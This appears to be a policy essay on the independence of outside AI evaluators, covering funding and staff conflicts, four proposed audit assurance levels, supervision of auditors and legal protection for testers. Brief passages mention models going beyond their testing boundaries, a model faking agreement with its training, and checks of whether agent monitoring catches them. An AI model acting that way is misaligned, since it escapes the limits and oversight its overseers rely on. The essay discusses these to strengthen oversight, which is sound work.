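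These donations could make an evaluator tougher or more lenient, and it is hard to tell which. An Anthropic employee who gives money to an evaluator probably wants it to be tough. But the donor's wealth may depend on Anthropic's share price, so a damaging report on Anthropic could reduce what the donor can give next year. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor, and there the same money might make it harsher. Publishing the percentages lets readers take this into account, and few evaluators disclose as much.

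Transluce isn't charging OpenAI for its six-week pilot, which starts in early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers the computing costs, must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can screen the staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are reasonable, but a company could also use this power to keep out someone known for finding problems. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI turned down. It would help if evaluators also reported how many of their proposed staff a company rejected.

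Some evaluators think refusing payment is the wrong goal. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair pay at market rates, as in established industries, as long as the fee never depends on the result and staff with a conflict step aside. This argument is serious because donors can lose interest, and an industry that needs hundreds of evaluators probably can't rely on charity to pay them all. But an evaluator paid a flat fee for this year's review still hopes the company will hire it again next year.

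The largest arrangement is a commercial one between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators to attack Anthropic's models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

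Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or from government, but says neither source exists yet, so it will fund the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small non-profit with one paying customer might not survive such a loss. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so news that Claude is unsafe could hurt its own sales. That conflict would remain even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluations.

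Anthropic's explanation for paying directly is fair for a first contract. It gets weaker each year, because the leading companies signed the White House accord within two weeks of the Accenture announcement and could presumably agree on a fund too. Without waiting for the others, Anthropic could give its evaluation budget to an independent foundation and let the foundation choose who gets the work.

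### A field where everyone knows each other

Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build the models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

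METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed industry ties in social media research, has a broader complaint about money. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its money and often treats AI as a threat to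 humanity. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

The comparison is effective but a bit unfair. A charity that fears AI will destroy humanity has an obvious reason to pay for strict evaluators, while someone who profits from oil usually has no such reason to pay for strict inspectors. The movement's critics in Washington may worry that these evaluators will be too harsh. But Bak-Coleman is right that independence depends partly on what the public will believe. METR similarly judges whether there is a conflict by considering whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the work materially less if METR published every detail.

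METR applies that test to itself. The closest thing to a shared rulebook is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. METR and Transluce both use it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says the AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently also work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are about to join. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

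One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but could still truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question. Someone who hopes to join a company has much the same reason to please it as someone who already works there, and possibly a stronger one, since nobody has promised them the job.

Bak-Coleman also lists Tom Cunningham, the economist who criticised OpenAI and left for METR. There he worked on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI. Readers might reasonably worry that he is biased against OpenAI by a grudge, rather than in its favour. He also knows better than most outsiders which questions OpenAI's economists wanted to ask. A good rule would require METR to disclose his old job at OpenAI and keep him away from final judgements on the company for a couple of years, but let him advise colleagues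 on what to look for.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, has more unusual ties to AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI chose it as one of four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors may be part-owned by a competitor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

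OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosures of conflicts and "cool off periods", which limit moves between jobs. Because the field is so small, long cooling-off periods can rule out many qualified reviewers. If 40 people in the world could do a job well and 15 of them had worked at a frontier developer in the past two years, a two-year ban would exclude over a third of them. It would make more sense to ban evaluators from negotiating for a job during a review, which would rule out almost no one, and to apply longer bans only to the people who sign off the conclusions.

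According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Commercial firms such as the defence contractor Booz Allen are an alternative, but they would mostly have business ties to those companies instead of friendships. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. A competitor would have the skill and a strong reason to find faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them and to steal ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, so reviews by competitors may be workable for products already on sale.

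### Four levels of assurance

If every outside review is called an "audit", a company can easily get credit for a weak one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much a review can establish. Lead author Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, works on standards and policy for AI audits but doesn't audit companies itself.

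| Level | What the auditors do | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, take less on the company's word, and assess risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
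| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and check more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, and rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do. At AAL-1 an auditor might read a description of the monitoring and ask questions about it. At AAL-2 she might inspect the logs and interview the engineers. At AAL-3 she might run her own agents through the system to see whether the monitoring catches them. At AAL-4 she would also need to verify that the company hadn't shown her fake logs, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

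Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies because a review of one model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. An auditor might correctly find that a chatbot is safe while the same company runs a more capable model internally with weak controls.

The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction or emotional dependence. California's SB 53 does not cover these social harms. But the proposal leaves out economic transformation, so auditors following it would not check a company's claims about jobs, and the economist with a shelved study on junior accountants would still have nobody to tell.

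The paper counts METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't work if a company tried to game the review. Those limits fit AAL-1 well. For its later review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, but it still mainly assessed a case that Anthropic had written.

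METR's November assessment, which used interviews and internal figures, came closer to AAL-2. But it addressed only one question, not the company's risks as a whole, and it still relied on Anthropic for the unreleased models' test scores.

OpenAI's pilots are probably further from AAL-2. Transluce has warned that its access will not be "employee-like". Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if a worried researcher tells Apollo that a test was rushed, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo may at least tell readers when this happens and how it limits the conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes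 critics who say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

No published review appears to have fully reached AAL-2, almost a year after Brundage and colleagues recommended it for the leading companies. Several of them work at organisations that could carry out the audits they call for, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in audits being adopted. That is a reason to treat their enthusiasm for audits with care, but their description of what weak audits can't show goes against that interest.

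### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the reviews under government supervision. Governments would set minimum standards for independence and skill, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. California's register of AI auditors, due by 2029, is a small step in this direction.

Accreditation on its own may achieve very little. Gujarat certified its auditors, but many still filed false reports. A licence shows that an auditor was competent when it applied for one, but someone also has to check its work afterwards.

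Experience in finance suggests that supervising auditors helps but doesn't remove their conflicts of interest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies still pay their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues note that the profession has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

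Letting people sue a negligent auditor would give it a reason to be careful. But an auditor who fears lawsuits may write reports so full of disclaimers that readers learn little from them, and a non-profit with 50 employees couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Liability would work better for narrow factual claims. An auditor should be liable for saying it inspected the logs when it didn't, but not for a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong.

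Publishing auditors' working papers is more promising. Auditors could keep a full record of what they asked for, what the company gave them and how they reached each conclusion, and publish it once its contents were no longer secret. Until then, the supervisor could hold a sealed copy. A careless auditor that never opened half the files could hide this much more easily in a confident two-page summary than in a full record.

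Government institutes don't need fees and can handle classified information. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. But governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and they have interests of their own. A government that wants its AI companies to beat China's, or buys their models for its army, may not want to publish a finding that delays those companies. Using both public institutes and private evaluators makes it less likely that one interest will influence every review.

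### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model without requesting special access, which removes most of their reasons to please the company. But the terms of service may forbid the most useful tests, such as trying to break the model's safeguards, and the company can close the accounts of testers who violate them or sue.

In the United States, testers may also worry about anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a study of how a chatbot treats lonely users, which has little to do with security. The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois AI laws protect employees, so they don't help outside testers.

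Suppose a university team creates 200 accounts that pose as 14-year-olds, to test whether a chatbot directs them to help when they mention self-harm. Halfway through, the company closes all the accounts for giving false ages. It would do the same to a spammer, so nobody can tell whether it wanted to stop the study. The researchers lose their data, and next time they may choose a safer subject.

In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. A law would be more reliable, since a company can withdraw a promise. The law could protect testers who register their study with an independent body, avoid real users' data, and wait perhaps 30 days before publishing a dangerous flaw so that the company can fix it.

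Companies reasonably worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Registration would deal with most of this, provided the company doesn't decide who may register. If it did, researchers would in effect still need its invitation. A company should still be able to block a tester who is about to cause real harm, as long as it has to justify the decision afterwards to someone outside the company.

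Legal protection wouldn't give these testers access to training records or unreleased models, so it can't replace embedded evaluators. It would mainly help with harms to ordinary users, which happen in public products and are mostly neglected by the safety frameworks. It would also be cheap, because the researchers already exist and the companies would only have to leave them alone.

### Security, cost and competence

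Companies have good reasons to be careful about which reviewers they give access to. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for running public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but called both near-misses. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond their intended testing boundaries at two of its outside testing partners.

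Each additional evaluator adds some risk of a leak. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, five would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. But the companies' own tests have also let models escape, and an evaluator who works on the company's premises and devices can take less information away. METR says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to available only to a small group inside METR (METR, 2026).

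Better technology may also resolve some disputes over secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders tested a Google model inside a secure computing environment without either side showing the other its secret code. The software limits what the hidden parts of the code can do, so the evaluator knows that they can't leak its test questions. Both sides must approve the test before it runs and agree in advance who will receive the result. The pilot fell short of its full design.

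Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. METR's November assessment took roughly half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person per year, that is about $530,000, far less than the companies pay their most sought-after researchers. Executives probably care more about delay and the hours their own engineers spend answering questions. A careful developer is also at a disadvantage if its competitors skip the audit, but that is a reason to require audits of every developer, not to drop the requirement.

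The objection about competence is harder to answer. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model fakes agreement with its training. A bad evaluator may be worse than none, because it can reassure the public about a danger it didn't know how to find. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, also stressed expertise, along with repeatable tests and access. But companies can't fairly use the shortage of experts as an excuse for long, because people learn to examine frontier models mostly by doing it, which requires access.

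Supervisors can also measure evaluators' competence. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for keeping inspectors honest, in which the inspectors' employer secretly changes something and checks whether they report it. An AI supervisor could similarly plant ten known flaws in a test version of a model. If an evaluator found eight of them, along with 12 real flaws, a rough estimate would be that the model had 15 real flaws and the evaluator had missed three. The estimate would be too low if real flaws were harder to find than planted ones, which they probably are.
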